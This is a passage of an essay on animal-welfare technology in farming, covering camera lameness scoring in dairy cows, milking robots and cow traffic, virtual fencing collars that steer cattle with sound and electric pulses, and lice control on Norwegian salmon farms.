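The lesion figures from the larger study cover only severe cases, and the vet scored 340 of the 991 cows whose feet the team examined. Neither study gives much reason to think the camera detects lameness better than a vet, but it has the advantage of monitoring cows every day. In the 90 days before trimming, cows with severe lesions scored 9.4 points higher on average than unaffected cows, so the camera's records may give farmers a warning they could act on.

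Szyc and colleagues tested their own system, which films cows from the side, on 832 recordings from Polish farms. It separated healthy from lame cows with 82% accuracy, compared with 87% for human experts. They counted grades 1 to 3 on a seven-grade scale as healthy and grades 6 and 7 as lame, and left out the borderline cows that are hardest to judge.

### The price of a missed cow

Farmers Weekly's *How a low-cost camera improves lameness detection for dairy farm* reports that CattleEye lets each farm set the score at which a cow is listed for a foot check. A company director suggests a higher threshold for older cows, whose walk varies more. An older cow may then have to walk worse than a young one before anyone checks her feet.

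In an invented herd of 200 cows, 50 are lame, and the farmer can choose between two settings.

| | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Lame cows found | 45 | 30 |
| Lame cows missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 45 | 8 |
| Cows to check | 90 | 38 |

The sensitive setting finds 15 more lame cows but requires 52 more checks, or about 3.5 for each extra cow. If a check costs £10, finding each extra cow costs about £35. A farmer who picks the strict setting is treating finding one more lame cow as worth less than £35.

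If early treatment saves much of the £300 that a case costs, the sensitive setting pays for itself and the cow benefits too. The farmer's and the cow's interests can conflict in mild cases. If catching a slightly sore foot early saves only £20, the sensitive setting is worthwhile only if the farmer values the cow's relief at £15 or more, so whoever sets the threshold is implicitly putting a monetary value on her pain.

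Farmers also dislike false alarms, so they lean towards strict settings. *The Importance of Low Daily Risk for the Prediction of Treatment Events* describes a survey about lameness detectors in which the options for false alarms ranged from 0% to 15% of all alarms. In the invented herd, 21% of alarms are false at the strict setting and 50% at the sensitive one. The share of false alarms is much larger for rarer conditions. One detector for mastitis, an udder infection, caught 70% of cases and correctly raised no alarm on 98% of healthy cow-days. Yet only 3% of its alarms were right, because cows had mastitis on 227 of 508,517 cow-days.

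*Supporting the Development and Adoption of Automatic Lameness Detection Systems* recommends finding out what farmers want before designing a detector. This makes commercial sense, since farmers who are tired of false alarms may ignore every alarm. But if a detector is built around those preferences, avoiding missed lame cows will be a priority in its design only to the extent that it is one for farmers.

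### What happens to a cow with a bad score

A lameness alarm helps a cow only if someone treats her. *An evaluation of early intervention protocols based on camera-based autonomous mobility score* (Cramer, Shepley and colleagues, 2022) tested whether acting on rising CattleEye scores helped cows in a herd of 2,300. The researchers selected cows whose scores had been rising for two weeks, put the odd-numbered ones on the foot trimmer's list and left the even-numbered ones off. Over the next 56 days, 11% of scores for the 64 listed cows exceeded the cow's previous worst, compared with 13% for the 68 others. The benefit looked larger for cows in their first lactation and for those with low initial scores, but the uncertainty ranges for both groups included no benefit. Three of the five authors worked for CattleEye.

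The trimmers in that trial could take only 5 to 12 of these cows a week. At ten a week, the sensitive setting would produce a nine-week queue in the invented herd, so more alarms won't help many cows on a farm that is short of trimmers.

The evidence for prompt treatment in general is better. In a trial where people scored the cows every fortnight, 78% of lame cows treated within 48 hours were sound two weeks later, compared with 66% of those left to the farmers' usual care. FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* reports a much larger effect for CattleEye, with severe lameness four times lower among monitored cows. That result comes from one large farm, and the article doesn't give the number of cows.

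Bad scores can also lead a farmer to cull a cow. At Highfields Farm in Cheshire, which milks 1,000 cows, the lameness rate fell to the low teens in percent after the camera arrived. But Farmers Weekly cautions that it is too early to credit the camera, partly because cows with persistently poor scores "are being worked out of the herd", which normally means slaughter. Slaughter may be the kindest option for a cow that nobody can cure, but culling a lame cow lowers the herd's lameness rate as much as curing her does, so a retailer that judged farms by that rate would reward both equally.

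### The Marks and Spencer roll-out

In August 2026 the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) announced it was introducing CattleEye's monitoring on all 46 farms in its milk pool. M&S says the system tracks each cow's mobility and body condition (how fat or thin she is). It also combines mobility with lying time, feeding time and social interactions into a "cow comfort score".

Farmers and vets receive the data, and independent vets will still visit in person. In trials, farmers changed the bedding of individual cows after seeing how long each one lay down, adjusted feeding times so that cows stood for less of the day, and redesigned some stalls. A lameness alarm alone would not have prompted these worthwhile changes.

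M&S has said much less about what must happen after a bad score. Its announcement sets no score at which a farmer has to call a vet, no deadline for treatment and no consequence for a farm whose cows keep scoring badly. It also leaves open whether M&S staff see the scores. FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026) reports that M&S has not disclosed how many cows the system will cover or whether farmers will have to pay for it. At CattleEye's usual price of about £1 a cow a month, a farm with 200 cows would pay about £2,400 a year, which it could recover by preventing eight cases of lameness.

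M&S has been more open in the past. FoodBev reported that when the retailer's milk pool had 37 farms, it had published each farm's welfare assessment from the certification scheme RSPCA Assured on an online map. Publishing camera scores the same way would let outsiders see which farms were improving, though the scores would need to be accompanied by culling figures to be informative.

M&S says the algorithm performs to the same standard as a trained welfare assessor. The published trials roughly support this for walking, although trained assessors often disagree with one another. The trials did not test a comfort score. Lying time, which is part of that score, is particularly hard to interpret because a cow may lie down for longer if her bed is comfortable or if her feet hurt. Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues (2026), in *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals*, cite a study in which lame cows lay down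 for 13.0 hours a day and sound cows for 10.9. Software that simply treated more lying as more comfort would give some lame cows a better score. Combining lying time with mobility could avoid this, but M&S has not explained how the score weighs them.

### When a milking robot lets a cow in

In an ordinary dairy, people bring the cows to the parlour two or three times a day, and any that are lying down have to get up. *Behavior of Cows in the Lying Area* describes this as a harm to welfare that robots can avoid. A milking robot stands in or beside the barn, and cows walk to it by themselves. It identifies each cow electronically and attaches the milking cups while she eats a ration of concentrated feed.

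The robot's basic rule for admitting a cow is simple:

milk her if hours since her last milking ≥ minimum interval

If a cow comes to the robot before the farm's minimum interval between milkings has passed, it lets her out unmilked. In the herd that *Dairy cows value an open area for lying down* describes, the manager set this interval according to each cow's stage of lactation, and staff took cows to the robot if they had not been milked for more than 12 hours. With a six-hour minimum, a cow milked at 8 a.m. would be turned away at noon and admitted at 2 p.m. If she had not been milked again by 8 p.m., staff would take her to the robot after that.

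Milking robots turn cows away because each robot can do only a limited number of milkings a day. *Temporal Distribution of Milking Events in a Dairy Herd* puts that limit at 150 to 180. A pen of 59 cows that each need 2.8 milkings a day would use about 165.

### Free and guided traffic

Barns differ in what a cow can reach without passing through the milking robot. With free traffic, she can walk to the feed, water and beds whenever she likes. With guided traffic, gates make her pass the robot to reach something she needs, usually the feed. In the strictest version, called forced traffic, she can get from the beds to the feed only by going through the robot.

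Researchers compared free and forced traffic in a trial with 85 cows, using each system for three months.

| Per cow per day | Free | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| Milkings | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Voluntary milkings | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Meals | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Milk (kg) | 30.9 | 29.8 |

Forced traffic mainly saved labour. Nearly a quarter of milkings under free traffic required someone to fetch the cow, compared with about 4% under forced traffic. Cows were milked more often under forced traffic but did not produce more milk, and they ate fewer, larger meals. In *Adapting Current Practices for AMS*, Bach (2018) warns that guiding cows ultimately reduces how much they eat, although total intake in this trial was similar under both systems.

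Forced traffic also seems to change how cows spend their time. *Behaviour of dairy cows under free or forced cow traffic* found, in experiments with a simulated robot, that cows under forced traffic spent more time standing on the slatted floor of the feeding area and made fewer trips there from their beds. However, some cows under free traffic never visited the robot.

Cows still queue for the milking robot in free-traffic barns. In *Milking time behavior of dairy cows in a free-flow automated milking system*, Solano, Halbach and colleagues (2022) analysed footage of 40 cows on a Wisconsin farm over two consecutive days. The cows waited for the robot for an average of 88 minutes a day, but individual waits ranged from 5 minutes to more than 5 hours. Cows that waited at least 2 hours a day lay down for 9.5 hours, compared with 11.1 hours for the rest. An earlier comparison of free and forced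 traffic, cited in *Time budgets of dairy cows in a cow-calf contact system*, also found an average wait of about an hour and a half, with large differences between cows.

The 88-minute average compares well with the 2.7 hours a day that cows in parlour herds spend away from their pens for milking. But the cows that wait longest for a robot may be more likely to become lame, since short lying times raise the risk. The Wisconsin study can't show how waiting affects cows that are already lame, because it excluded them.

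### How much choice the cow has

Makers and researchers often call robotic milking voluntary. A cow in a free-traffic barn chooses when to go, within limits, which is a gain over having to get up when the parlour opens. She still has to be milked, though, and a person fetches her if she stays away too long. When she goes on her own, it may be for the feed. Bach notes that feeding in the robot and guided traffic both rely on nutrition to get cows there.

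Dawkins's test of what animals want, seeing what they will choose or work for, must be applied carefully to milking robots. If a cow has to walk through the robot to reach her only source of food, her visit shows that she wants to eat, not that she likes the robot or even that she doesn't mind it. A closed feed gate is gentler than an electric shock, but it still works by making it worse for her to stay away. Free traffic gives better evidence of what she wants because she can refuse the robot and still eat at the feed trough.

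Other cows limit her choice too. In the Wisconsin barn, dominant cows pushed past the end of a gate to get in ahead of waiting cows, and some cows leaving the robot drove others out of the line. Cows in their first lactation fared worst, waiting about 2 hours a day in the early months of that lactation. The robot logs milkings and refusals, but with free traffic no gate records when a cow tries to enter and can't. A farmer who watches only the robot's figures could conclude that it is busy and efficient without noticing the cow that stood outside for 5 hours.

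Solano and colleagues suggest cheap remedies, such as a barrier to protect the cow at the front of the queue, an exit that leads away from the entrance, and a separate group for first-lactation cows. Putting fewer cows on each robot would probably help too, but cutting the pen from 59 cows to 50 would raise the cost of the robot per cow by 18%. Manufacturers have instead concentrated on faster milking so that each robot can serve more cows, and in their calculations they overlook cows' preference for coming at similar times of day.

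## Collars that steer cattle with sound and electric pulses

Some farmers now steer cattle on pasture without gates. Each animal wears a GPS collar, and the farmer draws a boundary on a phone. When a cow approaches the boundary, her collar makes a warning sound, and if she keeps going, it delivers an electric pulse to her neck.

Makers call this technology virtual fencing. Farmers use it to ration grass, save labour and keep herds off riverbanks and young trees without building fences. The pain of the pulse is deliberate, unlike heat stress in a chicken shed, which is a side effect of saving money on fans. A pulse that cattle didn't mind wouldn't turn them back, so designers have to decide how much pain to allow and when the collar should stop delivering pulses.

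### From a GPS position to a pulse

The collar calculates the animal's position, direction and speed, and compares them with the boundary (*Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle*). In *Independent scientific literature review on animal welfare considerations for virtual fencing*, a report for the Australian government, Fisher and Cornish (2022) describe what happens next in eShepherd, which the New Zealand company Gallagher sells.

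When a cow walks towards the boundary, her collar plays a tone for 2.5 seconds. If she turns away, the tone stops and she gets no pulse. If she walks on, she gets an electric pulse lasting less than a second, and the collar goes back to the tone.

Several exceptions apply. The collar gives no pulse to a running animal, because a frightened cow may only run faster. A cow that drifts forward as she grazes gets three tones before a pulse, because stopping for a mouthful of grass looks much like obeying the warning. A cow that has already crossed the boundary can walk back without any sound or pulse, whereas one that breaks through an ordinary electric fence can't get back so easily.

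If the pulses don't turn a cow back, the collar stops sending them and alerts the farmer. It also sends an alert when an animal stays more than 50 metres beyond the boundary for over 30 minutes, and it switches off after 12 hours without contact with its base station.

Welfare therefore enters the collar as a hard limit:

turn the animal back, subject to number of pulses ≤ *L*

Once the collar reaches the limit, it stops steering the animal, so the farmer temporarily loses control of her. This is safe only if nothing dangerous lies beyond the boundary. Fisher and Cornish recommend a secure physical fence around the whole property. The Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on the welfare implications of using virtual fencing systems* (2022), written for British ministers, says farmers shouldn't rely on collars to keep stock off main roads or railway lines.

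### Four makers, four limits

Fisher and Cornish asked the makers how their collars work. Halter is another New Zealand company, Vence is American and Nofence is Norwegian.

| | Warning | Pulse | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| eShepherd | tone, 2.5 seconds | 800 volts, under 1 second | 10 pulses in 5 minutes, then a 10-minute pause |
| Halter | beeps that come faster and faster, or vibration | up to 0.18 joules in 20 microseconds | pauses that vary by cow; number not given |
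| Vence | sound, 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds; strength not given | 20 pulses in 100 seconds, then a 3-minute pause; off after 80 |
| Nofence (cattle) | tone, 82 decibels | 0.2 joules, 1 second | 3 pulses |

Collars differ greatly in how many pulses they give before stopping. A Nofence collar stops after the third pulse. A Vence collar repeats a five-second cycle of sound, wait, pulse and wait, and can give an animal that stays on the wrong side of the boundary four rounds of 20 pulses in just under 16 minutes. That adds up to 40 seconds of shock, after which the collar switches off until somebody intervenes.

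A Vence collar allows 80 pulses, while the usual maximum in research trials is about five. There seems to be no scientific reason for the difference. Fisher and Cornish found no specific evidence for the limit of five, which appears to reflect developers' judgement that an animal that has ignored four or five pulses probably won't respond to more. If the developers are right, most of the 80 pulses would hurt the animal without bringing it back.

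eShepherd may have become stricter. Pinto, Bodt and colleagues (2026), in *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy*, describe collars used in 2024 that treated an animal as escaped after three successive pairs of warning and pulse. The collars had also become heavier, at about 3 kg compared with 2.1 kg in the earlier review. That is still only 1% of the weight of a 300 kg animal, but both Fisher and Cornish and the Animal Welfare Committee had asked for a welfare review before collars gained weight.

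It is harder to establish how much a pulse hurts. Fisher and Cornish estimate the current from published figures. For Nofence, 0.2 joules over one second is 0.2 watts, which at 3,000 volts gives 0.07 milliamps. In a 1986 experiment, most cows barely reacted to 2.5 milliamps, and some jumped at 5 milliamps. But the estimate spreads the energy evenly over the second. Halter says its collar delivers up to 0.18 joules in 20 microseconds, or 9,000 watts, so its peak current must be far higher than a one-second average would suggest. How the animals react to a pulse is probably a better guide than these calculations.

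Halter's *Addendum to the independent scientific literature review* (2023) compares the collar's pulse with mains-powered electric fences rated at 18 to 40 joules, which are at least 100 times stronger. *Electric shock control of farmed animals* (Grumett and Butterworth, 2022) reports an average of 4.23 joules across 128 power units sold for cattle fences, about 23 times Halter's maximum. The difference in practice is probably smaller still, because these ratings are maximums and long or overgrown fences lose energy along the way.

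Halter also says its system adjusts the pulse to each cow, using the lowest energy that will stop her from ignoring the sound. Grumett and Butterworth had called for this kind of adjustment but thought it might never be commercially viable. This should spare sensitive cows a good deal of pain. But it also puts containment first, so a cow who is more determined to reach fresh grass gets a stronger pulse, up to the maximum.

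Nearly all these details come from the manufacturers. The Australian government published Halter's addendum before it had been reviewed. The Animal Welfare Committee struggled to get operating figures because some companies regard them as commercially sensitive. Several published trials of eShepherd leave out the speed and pulse limits for the same reason.

### Why a shock the animal can avoid may do less harm

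The main scientific defence of virtual fencing comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In 2018 Caroline Lee and colleagues proposed judging such systems by whether the animal can predict and control an unpleasant event. A cow that has learned what the tone means knows when a pulse is coming and can prevent it by turning round. Until she learns this, she can't predict the pulses and doesn't know how to prevent them.

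Fisher and Cornish describe an experiment that tested this argument on 80 Merino ewes wearing hand-controlled collars. Some ewes learned that a shock followed a sound and that they could avoid the shock. When they later heard the sound, their behaviour, body temperature and levels of the stress hormone cortisol were no different from those of ewes left alone. Other ewes got the shock after the sound whatever they did. They could predict it too, but their temperature and cortisol rose and they ran about more.

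This is good evidence that control matters. It doesn't show that the shock itself is harmless, because the ewes that had learned to avoid it heard only the sound in the final test. In an earlier experiment, also with 80 ewes, a first encounter with the shock was worse than one with a beep or a dog's bark, but not as bad as being held by a person.

The argument also depends on the equipment working as the animal expects. Users have told the Animal Welfare Committee that a boundary can drift by two metres or more, so a cow standing still hears a warning and may even get a shock. Pinto and colleagues measured errors of only about one metre with newer collars, but on open ground that might still determine whether a cow gets a warning.

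A cow learns from a fixed boundary that turning round makes the sound stop, but if a moving boundary comes up behind her, turning round takes her into it. The Animal Welfare Committee says cattle in this position are likely to turn round and round. It says learning to cope with moving boundaries may take two to four weeks, compared with at least five to seven days for ordinary virtual fencing.

Removing a virtual fence can leave cattle uncertain because they could never see it. In a small trial, heifers that had learned a virtual fence spent the four days after researchers switched it off avoiding the place where they had received pulses, while those that had learned an electric fence walked through as soon as it was gone.

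Hunger weakens cows' control over the pulses in a different way. In one trial, researchers moved the boundary on most days to give ten dairy cows a fresh strip of grass, but left it in place on days 5 and 10. The cows spent much more time beyond the boundary on those days. They could still avoid the pulse by turning back, but then they would stay hungry. A farmer who leaves too little grass inside the boundary can therefore make the collars more painful without changing their settings.

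### Collars against electric fences

Most welfare trials compare collars with the electric fences they are meant to replace. In the most detailed trial that Fisher and Cornish report, researchers kept groups of eight Angus steers behind either a virtual fence or electric tape for four weeks, then repeated the trial with a second set of animals. Levels of cortisol products in the dung did not differ between the groups. The steers with collars lay down for 11.57 hours a day and the others for 11.84, a difference of 16 minutes. The steers behind electric tape gained more weight in the first set but not in the second.

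A Tasmanian trial kept 30 milking cows behind electric tape for ten days and later behind a virtual front fence for ten days. The virtual fence contained them more than 99% of the time. In the first three days of virtual fencing, the researchers found no differences in milk yield, milk cortisol, grazing or rest. On days four to six, the cows grazed for about 27% of their time in the paddock, compared with 33% at the same stage behind the tape. Their milk cortisol rose on day five, but it had also risen behind the tape, on day six. Because all the cows had the tape first, the trial can't separate the effect of the collars from changes in the weather or grass.

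Pulses usually become rare once a herd has learned how the collars work. Fisher and Cornish describe a 139-day trial of Nofence collars on 12 Angus cows. The cows averaged 0.6 pulses each per day in the first two weeks and 0.02, or about one every 50 days, over the next eight and a half weeks. The average then rose slightly in the last nine weeks, perhaps because the cows were testing the boundary. The trial mainly counted warnings and pulses, so it provides little evidence of how the cows felt over those months.

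A meta-analysis cited by Pinto and colleagues found that virtual fencing was not associated with worse welfare in cattle. This should reassure farmers who already use electric fences. The evidence on long-term stress is weaker because the most detailed comparison lasted only four weeks. The finding also can't show that either kind of fence is acceptable.

Many of the Australian findings came from a four-year, $2.6 million project whose commercial partner was Agersens, the firm that developed eShepherd and is now part of Gallagher. Independent researchers at universities and CSIRO did much of the work, which makes the results more credible than a company's own figures, but the researchers were still testing a partner's product.

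The results are much worse for sheep. In a Norwegian trial, only 9 of 24 ewes learned to respond to the sound, and the researchers removed five for severe reactions such as running out of control. Testing the ewes one at a time may have worsened these results, because sheep dislike being alone. In a later trial, ewes followed their uncollared lambs across the boundary despite the shocks, and the researchers ended part of the trial early.

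### What averages hide about slow learners

Trials with a dozen animals can reveal little about unusual individuals, so Pinto and colleagues followed 171 Angus and Salers beef cattle on a farm in eastern Germany for 12 days, starting on their first day with virtual fencing. All the cattle were already familiar with electric fences. The researchers switched the boundary off at night and moved it several times so that the cattle would have to rely on the sound instead of remembering a place.

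The collars gave 3,817 warnings and 1,544 pulses, an average of 22 warnings and 9 pulses for each animal. The researchers measured learning by the share of warnings that an animal obeyed:

success ratio = (warnings − pulses) ÷ warnings

The herd's average success ratio rose from 0.50 on the first day to 0.83 on the last. Violent reactions such as jumping and bucking were rare and became rarer after the third day, though stronger reactions increased again on day five. On day six, somebody accidentally put feed near the boundary, and the success ratio fell to 0.56.

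Differences between individual animals accounted for 39% of the variation in the daily success ratio. Four animals never heard a warning, while one heard 101 and received 11 pulses. Young cattle did better at first but were less consistent, and adults ended up with the highest scores. Salers received about twice as many pulses a day as Angus (0.79 and 0.40), although the researchers suspect this difference came more from the particular animals than from their breed.

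The study also reports how many pulses cattle needed before their first day of obeying at least 80% of warnings. Adults and young cattle needed about 8, and those aged 13 to 24 months needed about 11. These averages cover only the 102 animals that reached that standard, and the 69 that didn't must include the slowest learners. Some of the 69 may have stayed with the herd and rarely gone near the boundary, so it would be wrong to count all of them as failures.

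The success ratio can also mislead because it doesn't show how many pulses an animal has received. An animal that hears 100 warnings and gets 10 pulses scores 0.90, while one that hears two warnings and gets one pulse scores 0.50. The first looks like the better learner but has had ten times as many pulses. To measure welfare, a farmer would also need to count the pulses.

Halter reports preliminary results from a Tasmanian study in which most trained cows received fewer than three pulses a week. A few cows could still fare very badly. Suppose a herd has 100 cows, of which 95 get one pulse a week and five get 20. The average is about two, and 95% of the herd gets fewer than three, but the five cows receive more than half of all the pulses.

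Collars can give some cattle in a herd far more shocks and warnings than others. Grumett and Butterworth cite a trial with 12 dairy cows in which three averaged 3.3, 4.0 and 6.3 shocks a day, while others averaged one. The Animal Welfare Committee says two or three animals often receive 30–50% of a herd's warnings on a given day.

A cow may receive many pulses even after she has learned what the sound means. Some cows understand it and push on anyway because there is better grass ahead. *Training Rarámuri Criollo Cattle to Virtual Fencing in a Chaparral Rangeland* found that more active cattle typically had more contact with the fence early on. Researchers in another trial regularly saw dominant cows push subordinate ones towards the boundary and watch them get a shock. Collars may record the same number of pulses for a cow pushed over the boundary as for a bold cow who accepts them to reach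 fresh grass, but only the bold cow has the control that the CSIRO argument requires.

A low shock count can also be misleading, because a cow can avoid shocks without learning the warning sound. Colusso, Clark and Lomax (2020), in *Should Dairy Cattle Be Trained to a Virtual Fence System*, trained 23 cows either alone or in groups of five or six. Cows trained in groups were more likely to approach the boundary when later tested alone, which suggests that some had been following their herdmates instead of learning the sound. Such cows avoid shocks while the herd stays together, but one that becomes separated may not understand the warning.

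Giving slow learners more shocks doesn't seem to help them learn faster. Pinto and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of pulses an animal received in the first two days and how fast it improved afterwards (r² = 0.001). The researchers didn't assign pulses at random, so this isn't proof, but it supports a low limit on pulses and early removal of animals that aren't learning.

An animal removed from the collar system may still be able to stay with the herd. In one trial with nine sheep, putting collars on six kept the whole group in place, but putting them on three did not. A farmer might therefore leave the slowest learners without collars and let them follow the rest. The Animal Welfare Committee still recommends a collar for every adult until there is more research, partly because uncollared animals might wander off and distress those left behind the boundary.

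### How New South Wales writes limits into the collar

Virtual fencing has been legal for cattle in New South Wales since 2025, on conditions that reach inside the device. The NSW Government's *Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Regulation (Virtual Fencing) Amendment 2025* summarises the rules:

- The collar must use sound or vibration before any electric pulse.
- Pulses must stop at preset limits, and they may not start again until someone has assessed why the animal didn't respond.
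- Farmers may not keep using the collar on an animal that fails to learn.
- Users can set boundaries but can't trigger a pulse themselves.

The supplier must also train users, and users must be on the same property as the cattle when activating the collars. Someone must be able to switch off or remove a collar that malfunctions or distresses an animal. Companies should keep welfare data for at least three years in case of an investigation.

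These rules closely follow the CSIRO argument. The warning makes the pulse predictable, learning gives the animal control, and the rule on non-learners protects animals that don't learn, for which the argument fails. The ban on manual pulses stops a farmer who loses patience from manually shocking a particular cow, as can happen with a hand-held prod. A user could still shock a cow by drawing a boundary on top of her, so the app's design matters. eShepherd's app, for example, rejects boundaries that are too small or have corners too sharp for cattle to find their way out.

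The government's summary requires a limit on pulses but doesn't give a number. Fisher and Cornish had left this choice to regulators because the published trials couldn't settle it. A preset limit of either 3 or 80 pulses would meet the requirement, though a court might find that 80 causes unnecessary pain. For now, the collar makers seem to be deciding how much pain an animal may suffer before the farmer loses control of her.

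New South Wales also allows farmers to use pulses to drive a whole herd to a new place. Halter's collars use them to move cows to milking. If a cow stops, her collar vibrates increasingly strongly for 30 seconds, then gives her a pulse if she still doesn't walk. A cow may stop because her feet hurt, and unless the system detects this, the pulse punishes her for being lame.

The Animal Welfare Committee would be stricter about this. It calls using a virtual boundary to drive animals ethically questionable, and says a rear boundary should only follow them. It also wants makers to publish the strength and duration of their collars' shocks, and official welfare codes to set acceptable levels. If researchers find a reliable way to train livestock without shocks, the committee wants farmers to phase them out rapidly. New South Wales has promised a review after two years, but its summary includes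 no aim of phasing out shocks.

Fisher and Cornish described RSPCA Australia, the country's best-known animal welfare charity, as opposed to electronic devices that shock animals. RSPCA Australia's *Policy B7 Virtual fencing collars* (2026), adopted in January, still favours methods that don't rely on unpleasant stimuli, but sets conditions under which the collars could be used. The conditions include extensive research showing minimal harm in the setting where farmers will use the collars, mandatory standards and enough money to enforce them. Sellers and users would also have to record and report the effects on animals. The policy lists the expectation of a shock as a possible source of distress, so fewer pulses wouldn't be enough to show that cattle are doing well.

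Reporting would help most with slow learners. The collars already record how many pulses each animal receives. If companies had to publish the figures for the worst-affected 5% of animals, regulators could compare systems and use better evidence to choose a limit.

### Whether farmers should shock cattle at all

Grumett and Butterworth's objection applies even to well-designed collars. They argue that pain is bad in itself, and that people have a particular duty not to cause it unnecessarily to animals under their control. In their view, an electric shock is therefore justified only if it brings the animals a clear welfare benefit that nobody could practicably provide in another way. A good physical fence can contain cattle at least as well. It costs more and takes longer to build, but saving that money and time does not benefit the cattle.

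They also object on grounds of fairness, because better grazing may benefit every cow in the herd while a few cows receive many of the shocks that make it possible. Like Tuyttens and colleagues, they worry that automation takes people away from animals.

They still accept commercial development of collars alongside further research, and they see an advantage over electric fences because a collar can deliver a known pulse to a known part of the body. The Animal Welfare Committee applies nearly the same ethical test and cites their paper for it. Both authors sat on the committee's working group, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

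Defenders of the collars reply that farmers already control cattle in unpleasant ways. The NSW Government points out that electric fences, dogs and quad bikes can cause stress, and Halter adds shouting, sticks and waving arms to the list. The Animal Welfare Committee says that farmworkers who drive slow cows to milking often make them walk faster than they would choose, which is associated with lameness and hurts cows that are already lame. Wire fences can also injure wild animals and trap livestock in floods, whereas a farmer can remove a virtual boundary remotely.

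This reply is strong where a collar replaces one of those methods, but weak where it replaces a hedge or where the cattle would otherwise have roamed freely. It also doesn't answer the general objection to shocks, since Grumett and Butterworth criticise electric fences on the same grounds. Their test could still permit collars on land where physical fences are not feasible and cattle would gain from better grazing. The test would be harder to meet on an ordinary dairy farm where the aim is to spend less on labour.

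Nobody has yet shown that herding cattle with collars is gentler than using dogs, horses, quad bikes or helicopters. Fisher and Cornish found no published data comparing the stress of collar herding with that of the other methods. Herding with collars is certainly slower, which might suit the cows. In one trial, groups of 12 cows typically took one to two hours to move down a 344-metre paddock.

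## Lasers that remove lice from farmed salmon

The pulse from a cattle collar serves the farmer, but much of the suffering on Norwegian salmon farms comes from following rules that protect other animals. Farmed salmon, the wild salmon that migrate past the farms and the lice that move between them all have something at stake, though it is uncertain whether crustaceans as small as lice can feel anything.

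Salmon lice eat a fish's skin, mucus and blood. In large numbers, they open wounds and can kill the fish. A female can produce up to eleven pairs of egg strings, each with several hundred eggs, according to the Norwegian Veterinary Institute's yearly review, *Norwegian Fish Health Report 2025* (Moldal, Wiik-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026). The larvae drift for kilometres, so lice from one farm can infect neighbouring farms and wild fish.

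Lasers that shoot lice off swimming salmon have been on sale since 2014. Tom's Hardware's *3,500 laser-armed AI submarine robots patrol Norwegian salmon farms* put their reach at 112 million fish in November 2026. Farmers buy them largely to avoid other removal methods, which are hard on the salmon.

### A limit written for wild fish

Norwegian salmon farms may have an average of at most 0.5 adult female lice per fish. For six weeks in spring, when young wild salmon (smolts) migrate to sea, the limit falls to 0.2. Farms must count their lice every week and remove them if the average gets too high.

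A second rule determines how many salmon a whole stretch of coast may hold. *Norwegian aquaculture management and non-point source pollution* (Bakke, Pham and Armstrong, 2025) describes this "traffic light" system, which began in 2017 and divides the coast into 13 production areas. Scientists estimate what share of each area's wild smolts die from lice, and the government then assigns each area a colour.

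| Colour | Estimated deaths of wild smolts from lice | Permitted production | Areas in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | under 10% | may grow by up to 6% | 1, 12, 13 |
| Yellow | 10–30% | stays the same | 2, 4–11 |
| Red | over 30% | falls by 6% | 3 |

SalmonBusiness' *Traffic light system* reports that the 2026 decision could raise the permitted weight of live fish by about 8,300 tonnes in the green areas and lower it by an estimated 5,300 tonnes in the red one. The final cut may be smaller because some farms can get exemptions.

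Deaths of farmed salmon do not affect an area's colour. Area 4 lost 20.1% of its farmed salmon in 2025, more than any other area, and got a yellow light. The lice limit gives farmed fish some protection, since lice hurt them too. But the limit is lower in spring, timed to the migration of wild smolts, and neither rule caps how much farmed fish may suffer in the effort to meet it.

Since September 2023, farms that want an exemption from a cut may give each fish no more than six non-medicinal treatments. Moldal and colleagues note that there is no published evidence that six treatments are acceptable for the fish's welfare. The 42 exempted sites in areas 3 and 4 treated their fish in 3.8 weeks a year, compared with 6.1 at neighbouring sites. But some of them lost up to 4% of their fish in an average month, and losing 4% a month adds up to about 39% in a year.

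### What it costs a salmon to lose its lice

Farmers used to rely mainly on medicines, but lice became resistant to them. In 2015 farms reported 2,754 weeks of treatment with medicine and 201 weeks of treatment without it. In 2025 they reported 628 weeks with medicine and a record 3,918 without. A treatment week may involve only a few of a farm's cages.

| Method | What happens | Main harms or drawbacks | Weeks in 2025 |
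|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | water jets or brushes knock lice off | lost scales, split fins, bleeding, gill damage | 2,126 |
| Warm water | a bath at 28–34 °C for up to 30 seconds | pain, stress, injuries, deaths | 1,832 |
| Fresh water | a bath lasting hours | handling; lice may become tolerant | 841 |
| Medicine | a bath or medicated feed | usually fewer injuries, but resistant lice survive | 628 |
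| Cleaner fish | wrasse and lumpfish eat the lice | many cleaner fish die | continuous |

The weeks for the first three methods overlap because farms often combine them. All three usually require workers to crowd the salmon together and pump them out of the cage, which can cause injuries before treatment begins.

Warm water treatment conflicts most directly with welfare, because it removes lice best at the temperatures that hurt salmon most. *Warm water treatment increased mortality risk in salmon* calls the method controversial but says the industry badly needs something that works. *Effect of delousing strategies on salmon welfare and lice removal*, from Norway's food safety authority, Mattilsynet, describes a planned Norwegian experiment in which warm water was expected to cause severe distress during treatment. Mattilsynet had announced a ban on the method but did not carry it out. Combining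 warm water with fresh water lets farms use temperatures below 30 °C, which many fish health workers consider kinder.

Medicines generally carry less risk of injury, so lice's resistance to them has made life worse for the salmon and harder for farmers. Farmers therefore have a welfare reason to use medicines sparingly, even when a medicine would be the gentlest choice for the fish they are treating.

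Using cleaner fish spares the salmon any handling but shifts much of the harm to the cleaner fish. Farms put about 19 million of them into cages in 2025 and recorded 12.7 million dead, or about two deaths for every three fish stocked. Salmon mortality figures don't include these deaths. Many cleaner fish starve, get sick or suffer injuries when farmers delouse the salmon around them.

In the Veterinary Institute's survey, 80 of 119 fish health workers and inspectors named injuries from delousing as a leading cause of death among salmon at sea, more than chose any other problem. They ranked damage from lice much lower. This suggests that, under the present rules, delousing harms farmed salmon more than lice do, though lice could do more harm than the treatments if left untreated, because treatment keeps their numbers down.

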